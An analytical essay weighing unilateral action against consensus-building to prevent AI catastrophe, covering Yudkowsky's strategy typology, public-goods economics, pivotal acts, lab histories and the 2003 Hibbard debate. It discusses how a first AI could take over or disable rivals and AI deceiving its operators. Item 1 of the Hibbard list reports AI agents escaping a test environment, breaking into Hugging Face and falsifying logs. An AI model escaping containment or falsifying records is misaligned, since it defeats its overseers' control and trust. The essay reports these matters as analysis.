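# Acting alone or building consensus first to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe

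## What it means to act alone or to seek agreement first

Many researchers, company executives and officials think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. They disagree about whether to seek agreement before acting to prevent it. Some believe that a person, company or country that sees the danger should immediately do what it thinks is right. Others believe that lasting safety depends on broad agreement among researchers, companies, governments and the public, and that this agreement has to come first.

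Suppose the head of a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, comes to believe that the model her staff have started training is too dangerous to finish. She can stop the work tomorrow. But three rivals are only a few months behind, and if they carry on, people who worry less than she does will build the dangerous model anyway. She can instead keep the project going for now and spend the next year persuading those rivals and their governments to stop together, but her lab may finish the model before she persuades them.

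In this debate, an AI catastrophe means the death of a large part of humanity, human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* includes experts' 2024 Venice statement, which names two ways this could happen: loss of human control over AI systems and malicious use of them. The term does not cover lost jobs or biased software, however much harm they do.

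If the lab head stops tomorrow without the agreement of others who will be affected or who could do the same, she acts unilaterally. If she wins broad agreement on what to do before taking the decisive step, she follows a consensus-first strategy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that measures every party favours can still fail, because companies gain by leaving the burden to others and countries can sign an agreement while continuing in secret. Agreement can also lapse. A 2023 US order made companies share safety details of powerful models with the government, but the requirement ended when the administration changed.

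### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

How much agreement she needs depends on how many people have to cooperate for her plan to work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, sorted plans in this way in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008):

- A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to carry out some specific task.
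- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, though not all of them: most of a legislature, most voters in a country, most countries in the United Nations.
- A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because a single defector or a small group can defeat it catastrophically.

In this scheme, speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy. Slowing down a dangerous one is a majoritarian strategy and difficult, and halting one altogether tends to require unanimity. Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies were unworkable and local ones were usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is far easier than pushing through a global political change.

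A person can act alone without following a local strategy, as the lab head's case shows. She can stop her own project without asking anybody, but if the task is to keep the dangerous model from existing, her stopping is only one step in a plan that also needs most or all of her rivals to take part.

Yudkowsky held that people can choose among plans but cannot choose which kind of plan will work. A majoritarian plan fails if one defector can cause a global catastrophe. He held that whether one defector can do so is a natural feature of the space of possible AI designs, which people can no more decide than they can decide the speed of light. On his account, which kind of plan will work depends on how much damage one hostile AI can do and how much protection a "Friendly" AI (his term for one whose goals stay reliably good for people) can give.

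A majoritarian plan can succeed if the first powerful AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones. This resembles the world before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and the rest could do harm but not end civilisation. A law that penalised researchers whose AIs caused damage would not prevent every mistake, but it would not need to. If the first assumption holds and one Friendly AI, together with human institutions, can fend off any number of hostile ones, an easy local strategy becomes available.

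Suppose the first AI to cross some threshold of ability can either wipe out humanity or protect it from every later AI. One project could then settle the outcome for everybody. The case for a small group rests on this first-mover effect. The strategy is local again, but that project has to get the AI's design right on the first try.

The worst combination is a world in which one hostile AI can destroy humanity despite all the Friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building more. Yudkowsky considered this combination unlikely, but he thought it would doom us because people who kept building AIs would eventually build a hostile one. Only unanimity would help. A careful lab would not help by building AIs that choose to stay below a fixed level of ability, unless those AIs could defeat or prevent unlimited ones.

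The comparison with the speed of light seems right about the damage, since nobody can vote on what an AI of a given ability is able to do. It seems too strong about the defectors, because people have some influence over how many others are in a position to build such an AI. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) lists scarce things that an authority could restrict, including supercomputers, electricity and chip factories, of which it counts around 200 in the world. If only four companies can afford to train the dangerous model, unanimity requires the agreement of those companies and their governments, which is hard to get but far less than the consent of everyone on Earth. However, such restrictions would themselves need global coordination, as Turchin and colleagues note. The number of possible defectors also grows as computing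 gets cheaper, a point Yudkowsky made with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

Turchin and colleagues also use "local" differently from Yudkowsky. They call a solution local if it affects only one AI, for instance by aligning its goals or confining it, and global if it affects any AI that anyone might build. If a single project used the first superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) to prevent all others, Yudkowsky would call its strategy local because one group carries it out, while Turchin and colleagues would call it global because it affects every other AI.

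### Best shot, total effort and weakest link

Economists have a similar idea from the study of public goods. A public good benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply the concept to AI and expect markets to supply too little safety, because a company bears the full cost of its precautions while everyone shares the benefit.

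Earlier theory had mostly assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. The economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the efforts of three actors and X for the amount that all of them end up with:

- total effort (Hirshleifer's "summation"): X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
- weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃)
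- best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃)

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with city walls. A city's defence may depend on the combined work of everyone building a single wall, on the height of that wall at its lowest point, or, if the city has several walls, on the height of the tallest.

Suppose three labs, A, B and C, put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into safety. C is the careful one.

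| Efforts of A, B, C | Best shot | Total effort | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9 (the start) | 9 | 16 | 2 |
| 2, 5, 12 (C adds 3 units of its own) | 12 | 19 | 2 |
| 0, 5, 9 (A gives up) | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 6 (C moves 3 of its units to A) | 6 | 16 | 5 |

Under the best-shot rule, C should work on its own project and can ignore A. Under the weakest-link rule, every extra unit C spends on itself is wasted, and C helps by getting A to do more, even if that means C does less of its own work. The three labs spend 16 units in both the first and last rows, and whether the change between them is an improvement depends entirely on the rule.

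Best shot corresponds to Yudkowsky's local strategy and weakest link to his unanimous one. Total effort corresponds less closely to a majoritarian strategy, because one very large contributor to a sum can make up for two idle ones, whereas a majority must include most of the actors. With three labs, the conduct of the middle one, B, decides whether there is a majority, but small changes in what B does don't affect the maximum or the minimum.

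Contrary to what a reader of Yudkowsky would expect, Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short much less under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and that the best-shot rule makes the shortfall worse. This is because people can free ride when only the highest wall counts, by waiting for somebody else to build it, whereas waiting lowers their own protection too when the lowest point counts. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments with participants who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the predicted pattern.

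Varian's model suggests that whether the unanimous case is more hopeful than Yudkowsky thought depends on how many parties there are and how alike they are. If all of them have the same costs and benefits, then under the weakest-link rule the level of effort each chooses for itself is also the best level for the group. If they differ, the party with the least to gain per unit of cost sets the level for everyone, and each added party makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very reluctant. Both are weakest-link problems, but the economics gives some hope for a halt among three similar labs and not much for a halt among all the world's labs and states.

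Even that hope depends on each side trusting the other to contribute, as a two-player game shows. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reproduces the game from a textbook. Each player pays 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 only if both do. Each therefore ends with 1 if both contribute and 0 if neither does, while a player who contributes alone ends with −1. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers joint restraint but will restrain itself only if it expects the other to. The players can get stuck refusing, but trust is enough to get them out. In Varian's model, they avoid getting stuck if they move in turn and each can see what the last one did. They then settle at the highest level that the most reluctant of them would choose.

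The payoffs include no reward for continuing while the other side stops. A lab that expected to capture the market when its rival paused would not be in an assurance game. De Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes in this way between coordination problems, in which individual and collective interests mostly align, and competitive races, in which they diverge. Much of the disagreement about consensus is about which of these situations the leading labs and states are in.

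Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest link with a low-lying island whose inhabitants each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast, so the lowest dyke determines how well everyone is protected. Brooks pointed out that a nervous islander could build a dyke around his own land. Whether a careful country could do the same against AI depends on the threat. It might harden its power grid against attacks by weak systems, but it could hardly protect itself alone from an AI able to destroy humanity. Most real cases probably fall between the pure weakest-link and best-shot rules. Cornes (2007) treats Hirshleifer's games with those rules as the extremes of a range that also contains "weaker-link" and "better-shot" situations.

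### Four kinds of unilateral action

The term "unilateral action" covers at least four different things, though people on both sides speak of it as one. An argument for one of them can count against another.

Building something first is an attempt to be the best shot. Turchin and colleagues describe a version modelled on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs. It would gather the best researchers in one place so that the same people create the first self-improving AI and make it safe. Everyone may benefit if they succeed, but if they misjudge, everyone is exposed to the result, including those who would have refused.

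The lab head holds back when she stops her own project. She bears most of the burden and can reverse the decision next month, but stopping may change very little. Barrett's 2007 book on global public goods covers "mutual restraint", or agreeing what states ought not to do, in a separate chapter from single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts. The separation makes sense for AI because one lab can invent a safety method for everybody but cannot hold back on everybody's behalf.

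The lab head also needs nobody's permission to disclose information or issue a warning. She might publish test results that show the model to be dangerous, take them to a government, or give away a method for making such models safer. A warning can make agreement easier to reach, so even people who favour consensus first may welcome it. But she cannot take it back, and rivals may learn from it what is now possible. Giving away a safety method has a similar drawback because some safety work also makes AI systems more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues observe.

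Blocking others is the most drastic of the four, and ranges from sabotage to war. Turchin and colleagues consider a nuclear power destroying AI research centres on its own, and a computer virus wrecking chip factories as Stuxnet wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges. They judge the destructive options available today impractical and morally unacceptable, and expect even a successful strike to bring only temporary relief, because a recovering civilisation could build AI again. Some plans combine blocking others with building AI first. The most ambitious of these is called a pivotal act, a single action by one group or its AI that is large enough to end the danger from other AI projects.

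One willing actor is enough to build, disclose or block something. This can lead to the unilateralist's curse, the tendency of well-meaning actors to take a harmful step too often when any one of them can take it alone. Holding back, by contrast, fails if even one actor refuses. A lab head who stops her own project may achieve nothing, but she isn't imposing her judgement on the world unless she controls something the other labs need.

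People in this debate hold roughly one of three positions. Some want a group that trusts its own judgement to act now, because one success may be enough or because there is no time for anything else. Others want to build agreement first, because a single holdout could undo what a careful minority achieves. A middle group wants someone to move first in a way that brings others along. A lab might make a conditional commitment, a promise to restrain itself if named rivals do the same. Or it might begin pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and invite others to join. The three groups disagree mostly about facts: how often people who act on their own judgement turn out to be wrong, whether rivals respond to a lone move by following or by speeding up, whether each approach makes enemies who could defeat it, how long each takes, and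 which is more likely to work before someone finishes a dangerous model.

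## The case for a small group acting first

People who want a small group to act first usually begin with how long it takes to build consensus. In his 2008 chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky accepted that a majoritarian strategy sometimes works for people who have decades to spare. They have to build a movement from nothing, make it a recognised political force and defeat its opponents, and much depends on luck and on whether the public was already willing to listen. He warned that history books make this look easier than it is because they leave out the many movements that had no effect. A local strategy, he suggested, might need only a hundred million dollars and the right people.

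### Yudkowsky's argument of 2008

The money, at least, turned out to be available. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in 2023 that training a single model, GPT-4, had cost more than $100 million. But careless groups can raise that much too. Starting a project is easier than changing world politics, but that doesn't mean the project will finish before its competitors. The local strategy can work only if finishing first determines the outcome, which is why Yudkowsky's case rests on the first-mover effect.

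Yudkowsky described three ways in which the first AI across some threshold could decide the outcome for everyone. It might start improving itself and become superintelligent within weeks, when other projects are too few and too far behind to catch up. Two projects might be almost level until one AI gains the means to act quickly on the physical world a few hours before the other and uses them to disable its rival. Or the first AI might take over a unique resource, such as the computers connected to the internet, and then hold other projects back through economic dominance, covert action or persuasion. Even a close race can therefore have a single winner. As a precedent, he cited humans, who ended up with all the technology although chimpanzees are barely behind us in evolutionary terms.

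If he was right, it is enough for someone to make AI safe once, in one place, as long as they do it before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

All this depends on how suddenly AI improves. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps likely, partly because human ancestors became far more capable while the pressure of natural selection stayed roughly constant, and partly because an AI could suddenly acquire a great deal of extra hardware. He also compared self-improvement to a chain reaction. Let k be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, a single improvement leads to a limited total:

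1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

With k = 0.9994, Yudkowsky's own figure, the process stops after about 1,667 improvements. If k is slightly higher, at 1.0006, it never stops, but its speed also depends on how long each round takes. At 1.0006, the number of improvements per round doubles about every 1,155 rounds. That is nineteen hours if a round takes a minute, which would leave rivals little time to act, but 22 years if a round takes a week. Yudkowsky admitted he had no confirmed theory from which to calculate the answer.

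Some critics doubt that one AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, because countries and companies grow fastest by trading, and their trading partners gain too. The "Asian Tiger" economies outgrew the world while they were catching up, then slowed as they approached the incomes of rich countries, and a carmaker that refused to buy or sell anything would not grow at all. This argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI could outgrow everyone through ordinary commerce, but it is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky, whose scenarios mostly involve an AI that can take or make what it needs.

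The record so far supports the critics on speed. Language models have improved over several years as companies spent more on chips and data, and a handful of companies have stayed close behind whichever one was leading. The pace could still change once AI does most AI research.

Yudkowsky had a further argument that doesn't require sudden progress to be certain. It compares the results of preparing for each kind of progress:

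| | Progress is sudden | Progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for sudden progress | A chance of success | The preparation still works |
| Prepare for slow progress | Catastrophe | The preparation works |

An AI designed to stay Friendly through a rapid increase in intelligence should also stay Friendly through a slow one, just as a bridge strong enough for trucks will also carry cars. An AI designed only for a slow increase may not stay Friendly through a rapid one. If no rapid increase came, he expected that people could switch to making sure that most AIs were Friendly, and that the technical work would leave them better off.

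This seems right about the design of an AI but much less convincing about the decision to race. If the lab head hurries to finish first because she expects one winner, and progress then turns out to be slow, her preparation may have done harm by making her rivals hurry too and using up years that a political movement needed. Yudkowsky made the point only about technical effort. He also thought it acceptable for people to fail at both building AI and making it Friendly, since the disaster would be to build AI that wasn't Friendly. The argument therefore supports safety research aimed at the worst case better than it supports building AI. To justify founding a lab, one also has to believe that somebody else will build AI soon anyway and do it worse.

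### Pivotal acts and the objection to planning one

Building the first safe AI doesn't protect anyone from the next AI. Suppose the lab head finishes a safe model in March and a rival finishes a dangerous one in September. Unless her model is used in the meantime to counter the rival's, she has gained only six months. She still lacks a pivotal act, a term from Yudkowsky and others around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

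Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Preventing all hostile superintelligences would count. Copying fifty researchers into computers and running them at ten thousand times normal speed would also count, because it would give them time for centuries of unhurried safety research, even though it would not end the danger. Most people use the term more narrowly, and most of the dispute concerns acts that would stop every other project.

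The entry illustrates the idea with a deck of cards in which the red aces are good superintelligences and the black aces are hostile ones. Somebody keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card that changed the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but would not count. Curing cancer would not count either. The definition is strict because otherwise someone applying for an AI safety grant could argue that a paper on self-driving trucks and unemployment bears on human survival, since unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries start arms races. The strict definition has not worked very well. According to the post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the term spread after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021, and most people seem to have picked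 it up from context without reading the definition.

Acting first might appeal to a small group because it reduces the technical problem. The group only needs an AI that can safely do one sufficiently important thing, a "pivotal act", not one it would trust with everything. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that any AI weak enough to be harmless would also be too weak to stop all later AIs. To show how much power a pivotal act would take, he often used the example of burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run advanced AI. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought the approach replaces a messy problem with a tidier but harder one, and challenged readers to name any pivotal act in the past three billion years.

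A pivotal act would give a few people a great deal of control over everyone's future. Defenders answer that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but none exists, so the job falls to whoever is in a position to do it. They add that the group should use its power only to end the immediate danger, then hand the larger decisions to a process that leaves room for moral progress, without fixing its own values in place. The intention is decent, but nothing enforces it, and an AI able to stop every rival project could also stop anyone who tried to take the power back from the group.

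Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, objected that the damage begins years before the pivotal act. A lab that plans to shut down all other projects by sabotage or threats has to hire people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. These people will find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which will stop supporting the lab. As the staff grows, they will begin to distrust colleagues who sound like outsiders. Some employees will leave for other companies, which will learn of the plan and fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety. Frightened competitors take more risks to build powerful AI first. If the lab's team does build one, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

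Critch accepted two premises that lead people to favor pivotal acts: AI could cause human extinction, and if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build an AI that does. But he denied that the first careful lab must therefore stop the others itself. He argued that well before a lab can do that, it will probably have developed surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who did not believe in them and who can then help regulate the technology. He thought humanity should have some way to disable the hardware of an out-of-control AI, but he didn't want AI labs to plan it, partly because an AI asked to carry out such an attack might be deceiving the people who gave the order.

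The researcher John Wentworth replied by pointing to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Scientists had demonstrated frightening results and people had ideas for regulating the research, yet the world had not banned it. Wentworth considered this an easier case than AI, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and no huge industry profits from the research. This is a serious objection to Critch's hope that a demonstration will be enough. But it is only one example, and governments have done better at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have.

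In the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch complained that Wentworth was judging the act without counting the years of fear and suspicion leading up to it. Wentworth answered that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without showing that they were worse than the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. He believed that aiming for a unilateral act made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after allowing for how others would react. He gave no calculation, and another commenter remarked that nobody had worked out how the considerations weighed against each other.

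Another reader asked what the team would do after the act. If it destroyed the world's AI chips, every government would regard it as an enemy, and countries, more hostile than before, would rebuild the factories. The team would have to defeat every army or become the world's government, and an AI that could safely do either sounds about as hard to build as one that is safe in general. Defenders replied that destroying the chips would count as a pivotal act only if something also prevented their replacement, and that a campaign of AI-written propaganda might not provoke governments. The reader was not persuaded, because controlling the world's opinions also looks like governing it. This seems to be the most damaging objection to the plan, whose supposed appeal was that a pivotal act needs only a limited AI.

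Critch later proposed aiming for a "pivotal outcome" that many parties bring about together. His example was an "immune system" for AI, consisting of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that can shut down hardware running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one lab imposed this on the world. Several states and companies could instead build it piece by piece, each in their own territory, and no lab would have to recruit people who were comfortable attacking everyone else.

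Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the devices and what would happen to a country that refused to let anyone monitor its computers. Another commenter worried that extra parties and procedures could slow the most careful project while a less careful one carried on. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, US regulators caused a similar delay by blocking tests that might have been faulty, which prevented some harm from bad tests but allowed much more from having none. Both objections are serious, but Yudkowsky's questions are at least as hard to answer if a single lab uses the same devices without anyone's consent.

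### Labs founded to get there first

The companies that tried to put a small, careful group in the lead had a milder plan than shutting down their rivals. Critch was relieved that none of the successful labs he talked to accepted the argument for doing that. The companies thought a lab at the frontier could do better safety research than an outsider and could influence how everyone else behaved. They also thought they were a better group of people to win than their rivals.

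OpenAI launched in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders thought it important to have a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Some months earlier, Sam Altman had told Elon Musk in an email, later made public through a lawsuit, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI's 2018 charter said the organisation had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it.

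Several senior staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic describes its position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

If the purpose was to limit the number of competitors, it failed. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google's DeepMind, and Anthropic as an alternative to OpenAI. Two OpenAI co-founders also started their own labs, Musk with xAI in 2023 and Ilya Sutskever with Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Distrust played some part in this. In 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk that they both worried about DeepMind's head creating an AI "dictatorship", and that OpenAI should not be set up so that Musk could create one either. Critch described a similar fear, and this one arose without any lab announcing a pivotal act. Warnings about AI may also have added competitors.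 Altman said in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in building human-level AI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

It is harder to say how much this changed. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, computing was getting cheaper, and Meta and several Chinese companies had their own reasons to enter. Without OpenAI, the race might have started a few years later with much the same participants. That delay would still have been valuable to anyone trying to build a consensus.

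The founders also lost some of their freedom to slow down. Frontier models cost more than donors would give, so OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019 and took large investments from Microsoft. In November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The episode showed that the board could not easily use its legal power to stop the company. It was not a direct test of whether OpenAI could stop for safety's sake, because the directors had complained about Altman's candour.

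Anthropic's early history with Claude offers evidence on both sides. The company trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, which shows that a lab can hold back. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic put Claude on sale the following March, so its restraint lasted about a year and didn't prevent a commercial race.

Working at the frontier produced safety research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI from human judgements of its behaviour, a method that made later models much more likely to do what people asked. It also made ChatGPT a product people wanted to use, so it is hard to count the method as a gain for safety alone.

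Some people want a country to take the role of the careful lab. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that the US government would eventually have to take charge of developing advanced AI. He thought a comfortable lead over China would give the government time to make AI safe, and that it could then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they accepted its terms. This plan depends on the government using its lead to work on safety, which is difficult if nobody knows how large the lead is.

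The second half of the plan has had one rough historical test. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, offered to give up its weapons once an international authority controlled atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb in 1949. A country with a superintelligence might be much harder to refuse, but its rivals would then have much more reason to stop it from getting one.

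### Why Yudkowsky now wants a halt

Yudkowsky himself has given up on the local strategy. In a post on 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want an international treaty to shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

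Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons apply to careful labs as much as careless ones. Engineers make a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, rather than by writing it line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the AI will behave. Training an AI to succeed also trains it to act as if it wants things, which may not be what its makers intended. Similarly, evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, but humans ended up wanting ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people and would easily defeat them. They compare preventing this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot repair once it has gone, and conclude that the task is far beyond humanity's present knowledge and skill.

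They still hold, as in the 2008 argument, that one hostile superintelligence, built anywhere, can kill everyone, and that the makers of a superintelligence have to get it right on the first try. They no longer believe that a small group could do so in time. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that fallible humans could build a Friendly AI if they came to understand intelligence exactly. He named neural networks as an example of a method whose workings nobody could see. He also described a nightmare in which the field ended up with powerful, widely available techniques that could not produce a Friendly AI without redoing decades of work, and by his standards this is more or less what happened.

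He has also changed his mind about hardware. In the 2008 chapter, he declined to support limits on supercomputers because AI researchers would fight them hard, the benefit was doubtful, and the raw materials for AI were already everywhere, even in wristwatches and dishwashers. He wouldn't have opposed such limits very hard either, because he didn't expect a Friendly AI project to need the biggest machines. The treaty he and Soares now propose depends on monitoring most of the world's high-performance AI chips. This is at least conceivable now because the most capable models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than the ordinary chips in household devices.

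The premise that unanimous strategies are unworkable must have been the hardest for him to give up, since halting a technology had been his example of such a strategy. But the change almost follows from his old scheme. The local strategy relied on someone building Friendly AI. If nobody can build it, any defector can kill everyone and no AI can prevent it, and he had thought only unanimity would help in that case. He seems to have become less hopeful about the local strategy rather than more hopeful about politics.

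Kraus doubts that the alternative is this hopeless. Engineers can pause training, test a model and change it, which evolution never could, and today's AIs might help to align the next generation. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that methods tested on AIs too weak to kill anyone may fail on the first one that can. As Kraus points out, they don't make clear why they expect such a sharp divide between the weak AIs and the dangerous ones. If there isn't one, a careful lab could learn from each model before building the next, and there would again be some point in having such a lab in the lead. Yudkowsky's belief in sudden progress, which in 2008 led him to want a small group to get there first, now looks like one of the main reasons for thinking that no group should try.

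## The case for building broad agreement first

### Hibbard's argument with Yudkowsky in 2003

Yudkowsky had to answer the case for political action long before he called for a treaty himself. In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, criticised the Friendly AI guidelines that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had published. The institute expected any regulations Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable". It hoped instead that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, and that they would be the most likely to make an AI Friendly.

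Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objected that whoever paid for the computers running the most powerful AIs, rather than researchers, would choose the AIs' values. He expected these computers to cost five billion dollars. A corporation would choose profit, and a government political and military power. A well-intentioned researcher could not prevent this, because a rich organisation could read his published work, hire him or buy his idea, and a government could seize it. Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement pushing elected governments to regulate could force these organisations to protect everyone else.

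Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that there was nothing to fight over. He argued that few people want to destroy the world and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it fair ones, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would want anything as "small and mean" as a machine for making profits. Anyone who didn't know how would get an AI that did something else. He concluded that people fighting over an AI's values wouldn't know how to set them, and that the winners would bring about their own deaths.

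This reply assumes that anyone able to align an AI would also be generous. Today's labs can get their models to follow instructions most of the time without any deep understanding of morality, and a company that can do this has obvious reasons to put its own instructions first.

Yudkowsky also thought that Hibbard's politics made sense only on a model of AI that he rejected. He listed six assumptions behind it and disagreed with all of them. Hibbard answered each in turn, denying that he held some of them:

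1. *AIs are just powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals.* Hibbard objected to "short-term", because he thought foreseeing long-term effects was a key part of intelligence. People do mostly use AI as a tool in 2026. But in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to hide what they were doing, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026). No user had that goal.
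2. *An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory and kind of AI.* Hibbard replied that algorithms mattered too, but that nobody had managed to keep important ones secret for long. This has turned out roughly right for organisations that can afford the chips. The leading American and Chinese labs build the same broad kind of model, some months apart.
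3. *No AI rapidly improves itself, and everyone's AI gets better gradually at about the same rate.* Hibbard did expect a very rapid rise eventually. In a later message, Hibbard predicted years or decades between the first intelligent machines and that rise, which would give the public time to react. Progress has been gradual so far, but Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code merged into the company's own codebase, so this may not last.
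4. *AI morality is an easy problem, and anyone can make an AI that does anything.* Hibbard said he had never claimed this, and it is false. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.
5. *Government workers can look at an AI's design and tell whether its morality is safe.* Hibbard pointed out that officials regulate nuclear reactors. With today's models nobody can do it, in government or outside. Officials can test what a model is able to do, however. In 2026 they made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after finding capabilities like those that had led them to restrict two Anthropic models, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
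6. *Officials can understand some choices about AI on which society and the developers have conflicting interests, and the conflict matters more than the developers' greater competence.* Hibbard's examples were AIs built to maximise profits or win wars. The most important choice in 2026 is whether to build superintelligence at all, and if so how fast. A voter can have a reasonable opinion about that without knowing how anyone would specify an AI's goals.

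Yudkowsky was right that alignment is hard and that inspectors cannot determine an AI's morality from its design. Both facts count against having officials approve each AI's values, but not against stopping the work. If neither the builder nor the inspector can tell whether a superintelligence would be safe, an inspector enforcing a halt only needs to find the building that houses the machine, not understand how it works.

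Later that month, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to describe one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. He said no advocate of regulation had yet managed this. Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of law enforcement and sent a draft three days later. The draft required any machine that learns and can perform at least N operations per second to start with human happiness as its only value. The machine would learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Hibbard guessed that N should be 10¹⁵, which he thought would exempt ordinary computing but cover anything much more intelligent than a human.

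He offered two ways to enforce this. The stricter one would allow only a government project to build such machines. The looser one would also license private projects, put inspectors inside their design teams, and make the designers prove that they had complied. Under both, he would monitor chip factories, because they are much less widespread than chips. Powerful chips would stop working if somebody joined too many of them together without an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers, and treaties would set up an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

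Yudkowsky attacked the part about happiness. He argued that an AI with that value could drug everyone, or replace humanity with quintillions of tiny smiling mannequins, and would behave well until it was strong enough to do so. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would understand what really makes people happy, just as he knew better than to replace his wife with a doll and a tape recording. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, because an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too. But he also dismissed democracy as a source of "the illusion of infallibility" and said that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and wrote that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute.

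Hibbard never wanted a ban on AI because he thought that people would insist on its benefits and that outlaws would build it anyway. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he told Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, that he still considered it impossible even to slow AI down. He was also less afraid of extinction than of an AI that understood its rich owners' wishes perfectly and helped them dominate everyone else. Some people who want agreement first share that fear, and others mainly want to stop an AI that nobody controls. Both groups can support the same limits on development, though they may disagree once somebody works out how to make superintelligence obey.

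### Consent, information and the problem of holdouts

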